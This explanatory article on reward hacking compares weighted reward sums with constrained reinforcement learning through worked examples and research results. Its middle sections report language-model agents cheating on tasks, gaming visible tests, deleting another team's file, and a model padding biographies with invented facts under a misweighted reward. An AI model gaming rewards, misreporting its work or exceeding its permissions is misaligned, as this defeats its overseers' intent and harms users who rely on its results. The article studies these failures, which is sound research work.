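# Weighted reward sums and training constraints as defences against reward hacking

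## What are reward hacking, weighted rewards and constraints?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Reward hacking occurs when the program earns a high score but fails to do what its designers intended. Many researchers call this specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as meeting the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

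Designers can respond within training in two broad ways. They can add terms to the score, such as a penalty for each collision, and weight the terms against one another. Or they can leave the score unchanged, set a separate limit on collisions, and have the training algorithm enforce it.

### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a simulated warehouse, a video game or a software repository. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent also receives a reward, a single number.

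The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing actions. For every state, it gives a probability to each available action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, while a stochastic policy spreads it over several. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the policy by adjusting the network's parameters.

The return is the total reward over a whole run, also called an episode or trajectory. Many formulations discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a point earned forty steps from now counts for about 0.13 of a point today. The same policy can earn different returns on different runs, because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. What training tries to raise is therefore the expected return, the average over all possible runs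 weighted by their probability. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

where s stands for states, a for actions and E for the average. Anything that matters to the designer but has no effect on R has no effect on J(π) either, and training puts no pressure on the agent to respect it.

### Proxy rewards and true objectives

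Designers can rarely measure what they want directly, so they train on a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the true objective. They hope that the two rise together.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on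 average 20 percent higher than human players.

The expected return was high, so the agent had succeeded by the formula above. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Someone testing a learning algorithm could count that as a success, since the algorithm found an easy way to achieve the stated goal and the fault was in the reward. Krakovna and colleagues also argue that better algorithms can make such faults more harmful, because a strong learner may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

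Current language models still cheat when working as agents on software and office tasks, and their rates of cheating vary widely. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security startup Gray Swan, showed in December 2026 that, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the tracker's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using.

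Such rates depend heavily on the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when there was no teammate's work to copy yet, 33% cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute used a language model to search records of its tests for forbidden shortcuts, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because the model may miss some. All five frontier models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

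### The two formulations

Suppose a designer cares about several things and can measure each of them. The first approach gives every component a fixed weight and adds them up:

maximise w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

A weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. A common special case is a fixed penalty, which uses one reward R and one cost signal C, a separate measurement of unwanted behaviour. The designer maximises R − λC, where λ is a fixed rate.

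The second approach keeps the cost out of the reward and gives it a budget, d:

maximise R subject to C ≤ d

In both lines, R and C are expected totals over a run. The standard model for the second line is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Achiam and colleagues define it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem plus a set of cost functions, each with its own limit. The solution is the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet every limit.

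Optimising a weighted sum of expected returns is the same as training on one reward that already contains the weighted terms, provided that all the terms share one discount factor. This is because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. For this reason, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), citing work by Skalse and Abate, notes that designers can always rewrite a weighted combination as an ordinary problem with one reward function. Separate components may help people think about the design, but they don't change the kind of problem the training algorithm solves.

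A small example shows how the two forms work. A robot delivers parcels in a warehouse at one of three speeds. The invented figures below give its average results per shift at each speed, with one point for each delivery.

| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 | Score at λ = 12 | Within a budget of 3 collisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 1 | 38 | 35 | 28 | Yes |
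| Medium | 60 | 3 | 54 | 45 | 24 | Yes |
| Fast | 75 | 8 | 59 | 35 | −21 | No |

With a fixed penalty of 2 points per collision, the fast policy scores highest. At 5 points the medium policy does, and at 12 the slow one does. Going from slow to medium adds 20 deliveries and 2 collisions, or 10 deliveries per extra collision, while going from medium to fast adds 15 deliveries and 5 collisions, or 3 deliveries per extra collision. The medium policy therefore scores highest at any penalty between 3 and 10 points. The constrained form selects the medium policy directly, because only slow and medium meet the budget of 3 collisions, and medium delivers more.

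### What a weight fixes and what a budget fixes

A weight sets an exchange rate between goals. With a penalty of 5, one collision is as bad as five missed deliveries, so the robot should accept a collision if that allows more than five extra deliveries. Sometimes the designer wants exactly this trade-off. For example, a firm that knows the cost of a damaged parcel and the profit on a delivery can calculate a real exchange rate.

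More often the designer starts with an acceptable number of collisions and has to guess the weight that will produce it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no formula turns a safety requirement into the correct weight before training. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. The warehouse designer could read off the range from 3 to 10 only because the table was already complete. In a real project, each row takes a training run.

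According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), designers usually combine everything important into one additive reward, train the agent, and re-engineer the reward if the behaviour disappoints. The relation between a weight and the outcome may be non-linear, so doubling the weight may not double its effect. In the table, raising the penalty from 2 to 4 cuts collisions from eight to three, but raising it from 4 to 8 changes nothing.

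Finding the right penalty weight can take several training runs. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from ordinary deep learning, where at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven training runs, whereas a constrained method can meet the requirement in one. The paper adds that a weight has no meaning by itself, because it depends on the units and scale of everything else in the sum. A budget is stated in the units of the thing it limits, such as three collisions per shift.

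The two methods respond differently when the value of a delivery changes. If the warehouse doubles that value to 2 points and leaves the collision penalty at 5, the scores become 75 for slow, 105 for medium and 110 for fast. The fast policy now wins and collisions rise from three to eight, although nobody decided that collisions matter less. Under the budget, the robot stays at medium speed whatever a delivery is worth. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated robot tasks for this kind of research, makes the same argument about a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

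Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints help with accountability, because others can check a stated limit and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. In their example, a language model must produce no unsafe responses. If it is trained with a fixed penalty, it may produce a few in return for slightly more helpful answers, without anyone having written down that trade-off.

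Budgets also have a drawback, because they don't reward improvement below the limit. A fourth warehouse policy with 59 deliveries and no collisions would lose to the medium policy under the budget of 3, but would beat it by 59 points to 45 under a penalty of 5. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which further reductions in unsafe behaviour no longer make the system usefully safer. That seems reasonable for scuffed packaging but much less so for injuries, where a designer would want a budget of zero or a penalty alongside the limit. The standard budget also applies to an average, so some shifts may have five collisions and others one. Stricter versions exist, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations.

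Ramirez and colleagues limit their case for constraints to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool for a soft preference or for one goal among several.

### Loose uses of the word "constraint"

Many systems that their makers describe as constrained do not enforce a budget. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, compares a baseline with a "constrained" agent that trains on a penalty with a fixed weight of 2.0. Osei discloses this and leaves an enforced cap to future work. *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023) lists a reward with a weighted penalty term as a classic method for constrained optimisation. Penalties have long served as a practical substitute for constraints, but calling them constraints can lead readers to assume that a fixed penalty provides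 the guarantees of an enforced budget.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that constrained training, as usually implemented in deep learning, is algebraically a weighted sum whose weights change during training. The usual method gives each cost a weight, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the cost exceeds its budget and falls when the cost is below it. At any single update, the agent is therefore optimizing a weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues make the same point, describing a fixed penalty as the special case in which the multiplier never changes.

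However, the two methods are equivalent only for a single training step. The constrained method adjusts the weight during training by comparing the measured cost with a stated budget, d, whereas a fixed penalty keeps the weight the designer chose, whatever the cost turns out to be. To tell which method a paper describes, a reader can look for d and for the part of the training procedure that responds when the cost exceeds it.

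### How objectives combine, and whether they measure the right thing

Weighted rewards and constraints are ways of combining measurements, and they do little to ensure that the measurements capture what the designer cares about. In the boat race, for example, OpenAI could have strictly limited crashes and fires. The boat might still have circled the lagoon, only more carefully, because no part of the reward depended on finishing the race.

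Someone still has to write the cost function for constrained training, and a badly written cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward can. Critics therefore say that constraints move the specification problem without solving it. Ray and colleagues reply that constraints can work alongside methods that learn from human judgements, since the techniques that learn a reward from people can also learn a cost. They also conjecture that prohibitions will carry over between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be of little use for the next. This argument supports keeping constraints separate from rewards, but it doesn't show that any particular cost function is accurate.

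The cost signal can fail even when the penalty or constraint applied to it is sound, and vice versa. If the warehouse robot's collision sensor registers only hard impacts, a policy can stay within a limit of three recorded collisions per shift while scraping along the shelving all day. If the sensor is perfect but the penalty is 2 points, the penalty is too small to stop the robot from driving fast and colliding eight times a shift.

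## Can an agent still gain by cheating when the reward has many terms?

An agent can gain by cheating however many terms its reward has, because training raises the weighted total rather than each term separately. If a cheat lowers one term a little but adds more to the total through the others, the total goes up. The weights determine how large a drop in one term the gains in the others can offset.

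### When a cheat pays

Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for each parcel it scans as delivered and loses 5 points per collision. When its designer discovers that it sometimes scans parcels at the loading door and leaves them there, she adds a third term, w points for each parcel that is on the right shelf at a later check. The invented figures below compare honest work at medium speed with scanning at the door.

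| Policy | Scans | Parcels on the right shelf | Collisions | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 2 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 55 | 3 | 100 | 155 | 210 |
| Scans at the door | 100 | 30 | 1 | 125 | 155 | 185 |

Scanning at the door adds 40 scans and avoids 2 collisions, which together bring in 50 points. It also leaves 25 fewer parcels on the right shelf, which costs 25w points. The cheat pays while w is below 2 and stops paying above it. More generally, if cheating changes each component Rᵢ by an amount ΔRᵢ, it pays whenever

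w₁ΔR₁ + w₂ΔR₂ + … + wₙΔRₙ > 0

A term on which honest work and cheating score equally adds nothing to this sum. The designer could add terms for battery use, noise and tyre wear, but if the cheat left all three unchanged, the agent would gain as much from it as before.

Setting w just above 2 stops this cheat but may not stop others. If the robot learns to put 35 parcels on the right shelf while still scanning 100, it gives up 20 correctly shelved parcels, and the break-even weight rises to 2.5. A much larger w would leave a safety margin, but it would also make the other reward terms matter less by comparison. At w = 10, one more parcel on the right shelf would offset the penalty for two collisions.

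### Crash rates in published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated how much of one term offsets a given amount of another in rewards used to train simulated self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 publications and examined ten closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. Most of the ten rewards add up three to five terms, such as progress, speed, lane keeping and collisions.

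Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares leaving the car parked with driving well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nearly everyone would rather leave the car parked. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of them the crash scored higher.

For example, the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, has five terms, including 1 point for each metre of progress and a penalty of 0.00002 points for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculate that, on a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 points and a parked car scores none. The parked car would score higher only if the collision penalty exceeded 501 points, about 25 million times the published weight.

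For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated an indifference point, the success rate at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. If p is the probability of a successful trip, it solves

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 point for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A parked car scores −1 by the time limit, a successful crossing 0.8 and a crash −10.1. Solving for p gives 0.835, so driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. With crossings of roughly 20 metres, that is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

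Under the strictest of the nine rewards, an agent breaks even if it crashes about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. By the same calculation, the collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 points to around 180,000 for an agent to break even at those drivers' crash rate.

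These figures rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. They also describe what the rewards favour, not how the trained cars drove. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, perhaps because designers had already removed them by tuning the rewards. All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may work only with the algorithm and length of training that the designers tested.

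There is a practical reason to set collision penalties low. An agent that still crashes often may learn only to stay parked if the penalty is realistic. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to a realistic level as the agent's driving improves.

### Trading truth for detail

In the driving study, the researchers calculated what a reward would favour. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a language model on a reward with several terms and watched it make such a trade. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for one-paragraph biographies of famous people and scored each one by

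R = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × detail + w₃ × quality − coherence penalty

Correctness is the share of factual claims that a checking model finds supported by the person's Wikipedia article. Detail is the number of claims divided by 15, with a maximum of 1. Quality is another model's rating of the text, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The coherence penalty is 1 − min(g/15, 1), where g is the school grade level of the prose. The penalty is zero at grade 15 and above.

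In the control version, the three positive terms had equal weights. In the hackable version, Wong and colleagues changed only the weight on detail, from 1 to 2. They trained each version ten times with different random seeds, for 200 steps, and report these average scores on test prompts:

| Model | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Trained with equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
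| Trained with double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

When the weight on detail was doubled, the model padded its biographies with exact dates, award years and institutions, many of them invented. On average, the checker found no support for 89% of the claims, compared with 51% after training with equal weights and 77% before training. These rates overstate the share of false claims, because the checker saw only the opening of each article and counted anything missing from it as unsupported. Even so, the padding added little real information. Judging from the scores, the model made about 14 claims per biography, with support for fewer than two, while the equal-weight model made between five and six, with support for nearly three.

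Wong and colleagues count a biography as hacked if its correctness is below 0.20 and its detail is above 0.70. Their best intervention, a penalty from a stronger language model acting as judge, cut the share of hacked biographies by 86.2 percentage points, so at least 86.2% must have been hacked without it.

In the table, the padded biographies score 0.59 higher on detail than the equal-weight model's biographies, but 0.38 lower on correctness and 0.15 lower on quality. With detail counted twice, the gain adds 1.18 points to the reward and the losses subtract 0.53. Leaving aside the coherence penalty, the weight on correctness would have to rise from 1 to about 2.7 for the losses to cancel the gain.

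Padding also scored slightly higher than accurate writing at equal weights, about 1.46 points to 1.40, but training with those weights did not lead to padding. The advantage may have been too small to draw the model away from accurate writing, whereas doubling the weight on detail raised the advantage to 0.65. Wong and colleagues point out that long, accurate biographies would have scored higher than either. A small model probably doesn't know enough facts to write them, and inventing facts is easier than learning them.

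*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had already studied wrong weights, under the name misweighting, where the proxy reward and the true objective include the same aims but weight them differently. Pan and colleagues built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability through model size, training time and other factors. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. However, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), training on the faulty proxy led to reward hacking in only five of the nine settings Pan and colleagues tested.

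Wrong weights can also hide inside what appears to be a single term. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and those choices may reflect features that have little to do with a good answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents such a reward as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is how acceptable the answer really is, s is an irrelevant feature that people happened to favour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0.1, and another has q = 0.6 and s = 1. The worse answer earns the higher reward whenever α is below 0.75. Unlike the warehouse designer, the developer cannot simply correct the weight, because the reward model outputs only r.

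### Rewards that can never be hacked against each other

Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy reward is safe however hard an agent optimises it. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a higher expected return under one never means a lower expected return under the other.

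The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms earns more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but it is worth 1 point to the owner instead of 2.

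The two-room proxy is harmless only if each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can also clean rooms with set probabilities. For example, one policy might clean the attic 60% of the time and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy gives the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

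Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent can almost always raise its return under one reward while lowering its return under another. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for each action multiplied by how often the policy takes it. Returns are therefore linear in these frequencies. If an agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction, it can adjust the frequencies in every direction too. When two returns rise in different directions, some small adjustment must then raise one and lower the other.

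The theorem applies to any set of policies that contains a region with room for such adjustments, including the set of all stochastic policies. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem still applies when the set is limited to policies that score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic ones, because both sets contain such a region.

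A weighted sum is itself a single reward, so the theorem applies to it however many terms it has. Extra terms may bring the proxy's ranking of policies closer to the true one, but unless the rankings match exactly, they will put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Even a reward that includes all of the designer's aims is generally hackable if one weight is slightly wrong.

Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, every reward has at least one useful unhackable partner, a second reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently but never reverses the order of two. All deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. Neural networks fall between the two cases. A network usually has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are state-action combinations, so its possible policies may form an infinite set without the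 region that the theorem needs. Skalse and colleagues give one such set that allows unhackable pairs and one that does not, and they leave the general question open.

The definition is also very demanding. A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if training would never reach either policy or the loss would be tiny. The definition counts policies with low proxy reward and high true value, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict and proves a narrower result that compares only the trained policy with a reference policy.

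### Whether a constraint escapes the theorem

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the available policies, by limiting optimisation, or by using methods that don't maximise a reward. They list constrained reinforcement learning among the possible alternatives. A constraint shrinks the set of policies, but whether this avoids the theorem depends on the shape of the remaining set.

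A cost budget usually does not rule out reward hacking. Suppose some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. A small enough change to its action probabilities changes the cost only slightly, so all nearby policies meet the budget too. The feasible set (all policies within budget) therefore contains the kind of region to which the theorem applies. Within that set, the reward and the true objective remain hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

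The argument still holds when the designer forbids an action entirely by setting its budget to zero. Every feasible policy must then give that action a probability of exactly zero, which has the same effect as deleting it from the environment. The agent can still vary the probabilities of the remaining actions, so the argument applies to this smaller problem.

A constraint can still remove particular hacks and limit the damage from others. If the warehouse designer requires at least 50 parcels on the right shelf, the requirement rules out both ways of cheating described above, however many points a scan earns. The robot could still shelve 50 parcels instead of 55 and use the spare time to scan others at the door. The reward remains hackable, but the requirement limits the loss to five parcels. A budget of three collisions rules out neither cheat, because the robot has only one collision when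 it scans at the door.

### Aims that the reward leaves out

So far, the cheating robot has lost points for misplaced parcels, but too few to deter it. When a reward omits something, the agent loses no reward by sacrificing it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with a fixed number of attributes that a person values, only some of which appear in the agent's reward. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

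Their example is a service that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and because attention is limited, A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. The designers reward only A and B, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that A and B start at 1, that C and D start at 7, and that none can fall below zero. The proxy reward is then 2 and the true value 16. As the agent shifts resources towards A and B, both figures rise at first, so someone who checked only the early results would see no problem. When all four attributes reach 5, the proxy is 10 and the true value 20. The agent then continues until A and B are each about 7.1 and C and D are zero. At that point the proxy has risen to about 14.1, but the true value has fallen to the same figure, below its starting value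 of 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its reward ends at its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which the true value can fall without limit. Roughly, states of the world far enough away in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns can create these conditions, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the losses elsewhere matter more. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designers leave out, so adding a third term to the recommender's reward would still leave the fourth attribute unprotected.

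A constraint can prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and its reward is the true value calculated with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the reward is a real gain. In the numerical example, however, holding C and D at 7 keeps A and B at 1, so nothing improves. A minimum of 5 for each would let the agent reach the best possible total of 20. Both rules require the designer to identify and measure diversity and well-being, which the designer left out because they were hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is hard.

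### When extra terms make cheating harder

An extra term helps when cheating lowers its score and the agent cannot easily raise it again. Suppose the warehouse designer leaves w at 1, where scanning at the door wins by 25 points, and subtracts a point for each customer complaint. If honest work leads to 5 complaints and cheating to 35, honest work scores 95 points and cheating scores 90. Neither the shelf check nor the complaints term alone would be enough to make honest work score higher.

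This works because complaints come from customers and not from the robot's own scans. If the designer instead counted parcels that the scanning system lists as missing, a false scan would satisfy both measures. Developers of language models combine reward signals for similar reasons. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pools the votes of several reward models because any single one may be unreliable. Pooling helps less if all the models make the same mistakes.

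Wong and colleagues added the coherence penalty to the biography reward after an earlier model had learned to write extremely simple statements instead of coherent sentences. The penalty discouraged simplistic writing, but it disappears at grade 15. The padded biographies commonly reached grade 25 or higher, so the penalty did not discourage their overloaded sentences.

New terms can also give the agent new ways to score well while driving badly. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 driving publications rewarded not only outcomes, such as arriving safely, but also habits associated with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. One reward subtracts points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

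## Which behaviours can no choice of weights produce?

No fixed weights reliably produce behaviour that the designer wants only part of the time, and some compromises between goals do not score highest under any weights. In the warehouse example, the penalty determined whether slow, medium or fast driving scored highest, and these speeds led to 1, 3 and 8 collisions per shift respectively. No penalty reliably leads to an average of 5. If the designer instead limited collisions to an average of 5 per shift, the robot could drive at medium speed on 60% of shifts and fast on the other 40%, and would average 66 deliveries per shift.

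### A risk worth taking 30% of the time

The same problem appears in a single decision. Suppose an agent chooses between a risky action, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a safe action, with a reward and cost of 0. Its average cost must not exceed 0.3. If the agent takes the risk with probability p, its expected reward and expected cost are both p, so the best it can do within the budget is to take the risk 30% of the time.

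With a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost, the expected score is

p − λp = (1 − λ)p

The score rises with p when λ is below 1, so the agent should always take the risk, and falls with p when λ is above 1, so the agent should never take it. When λ is exactly 1, every value of p scores 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer 30%. As λ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the average cost of the best policy drops from 1 to 0 without stopping at 0.3.

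Tuning the weight more finely doesn't help, because the score is a straight line in p, so it is either highest at one end or the same everywhere. Something similar holds for longer tasks. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that a standard problem with one reward always has at least one deterministic optimal policy. With a budget, however, every deterministic policy may be worse than a stochastic one.

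### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose an agent has two goals and only three deterministic policies, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on those goals. The designer gives the first goal a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w.

| Weight on the first goal | Score of (10, 0) | Score of (4, 4) | Score of (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

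Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two goals, and the weights sum to 1. The middle policy's weighted score is always 4, and at least one of the other two always scores 5 or more, so no choice of weights selects the middle policy. A constraint can select it if the designer requires at least 4 on the second goal and maximises the first, because (10, 0) fails the requirement and (4, 4) beats (0, 10) on the first goal.

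Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner choosing between sites. One site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies two clients with different interests, yet there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most.

The case for the middle policy weakens if the agent may choose at random. A coin toss between the two extremes averages (5, 5), which is better than the middle policy on both goals. To meet the requirement of 4 on the second goal, the agent could follow (10, 0) on 60% of runs and (0, 10) on 40%, for an average of (6, 4).

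### Whether averages or single runs count

The coin toss scores well only on average, because each run still gives 10 on one goal and nothing on the other. That may not matter if the goals are deliveries to two shops over a year. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) gives an example where it does matter, a treatment plan that trades the chance of a cure against side effects. A patient undergoes the treatment once, so the result of that one run is what counts.

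Their main example is a spaceship that delivers cargo to another planet and returns with the payment. For each leg it can take a slow, safe route, a direct route with pirates, or an unreliable teleporter. The aim is to minimise average travel time while completing at least 88% of missions.

| Plan | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route out, safe route back | 90% | 14.5 |
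| Teleporter out, safe route back | 85% | 8.5 |
| Safe route both ways | 100% | 22 |
| Random choice: teleporter plan 65% of the time, safe plan 35% | 90.25% | 13.2 |

Going out directly and returning safely is the best deterministic plan that meets the requirement, but no choice of weights on success and time produces it, because the random plan beats it on both measures. Vamplew and colleagues add that the random plan's varied behaviour may be unsuitable where people need consistent results. If the designer instead wanted every mission to meet the threshold, the ship would have to take the safe route both ways.

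They also show that a threshold can lead to a poor plan if the agent applies it one decision at a time. At the far planet, the direct route home succeeds 90% of the time and is faster than the safe route, so the agent chooses it. Going out by the direct route as well would cut the overall success rate to 81%, which is below the threshold, so the agent has to go out by the safe route. This plan completes 90% of missions but takes 19.9 units of time, whereas going out by the direct route and returning by the safe one would take 14.5.

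People may also object to random behaviour for reasons other than performance. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that if a website or a self-driving car chooses its actions at random, its makers will find its decisions hard to explain and account for. But ruling out randomness leaves only the safe action within budget in the 30% example. In larger problems, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

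### Pareto fronts and convex hulls

Both examples can be explained geometrically. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. If the agent must be deterministic, all three policies in the second example are on the front, because each does better than each of the others on at least one goal.

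We can plot each policy as a point, with its score on one goal along each axis. A choice of weights sets the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means sliding that line outwards until it is about to leave the last of the points. Roijers and colleagues use the term "convex hull" for the set of points that some such line touches last. The point (4, 4) lies behind the line joining (10, 0) and (0, 10), so a sliding line always passes it before reaching at least one of those two points.

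Stochastic policies fill in the line between the extremes. The coin toss then dominates the point (4, 4), which drops off the Pareto front, leaving a flat edge where the front had a dent. A line with the same slope as this edge touches all of it, while a line with any other slope touches only an end. The constrained optimum in the 30% example lies partway along such an edge.

### The reward hypothesis

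The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of one reward. Szepesvári argues that this reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals, and gives a two-state example.

An agent starts in either the left or the right state and makes one choice. In the right state it earns 1 on both the reward and a second signal. In the left state it can stay, for 0 on both, or move right, for a reward of 1 and −1 on the second signal. The second signal must average at least 0. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that starts on the left three-quarters of the time. The best policy that meets the requirement is to stay with probability 2/3 when starting on the left, which gives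 an average reward of 0.5. Always staying gives 0.25, and always moving violates the requirement.

If the agent starts on the left only half the time, always moving meets the requirement and becomes the best policy. The best action in the left state therefore depends on how often the agent starts in the right state, where it builds up a surplus on the second signal. By contrast, in an ordinary problem with one reward, some policy is best from every starting state.

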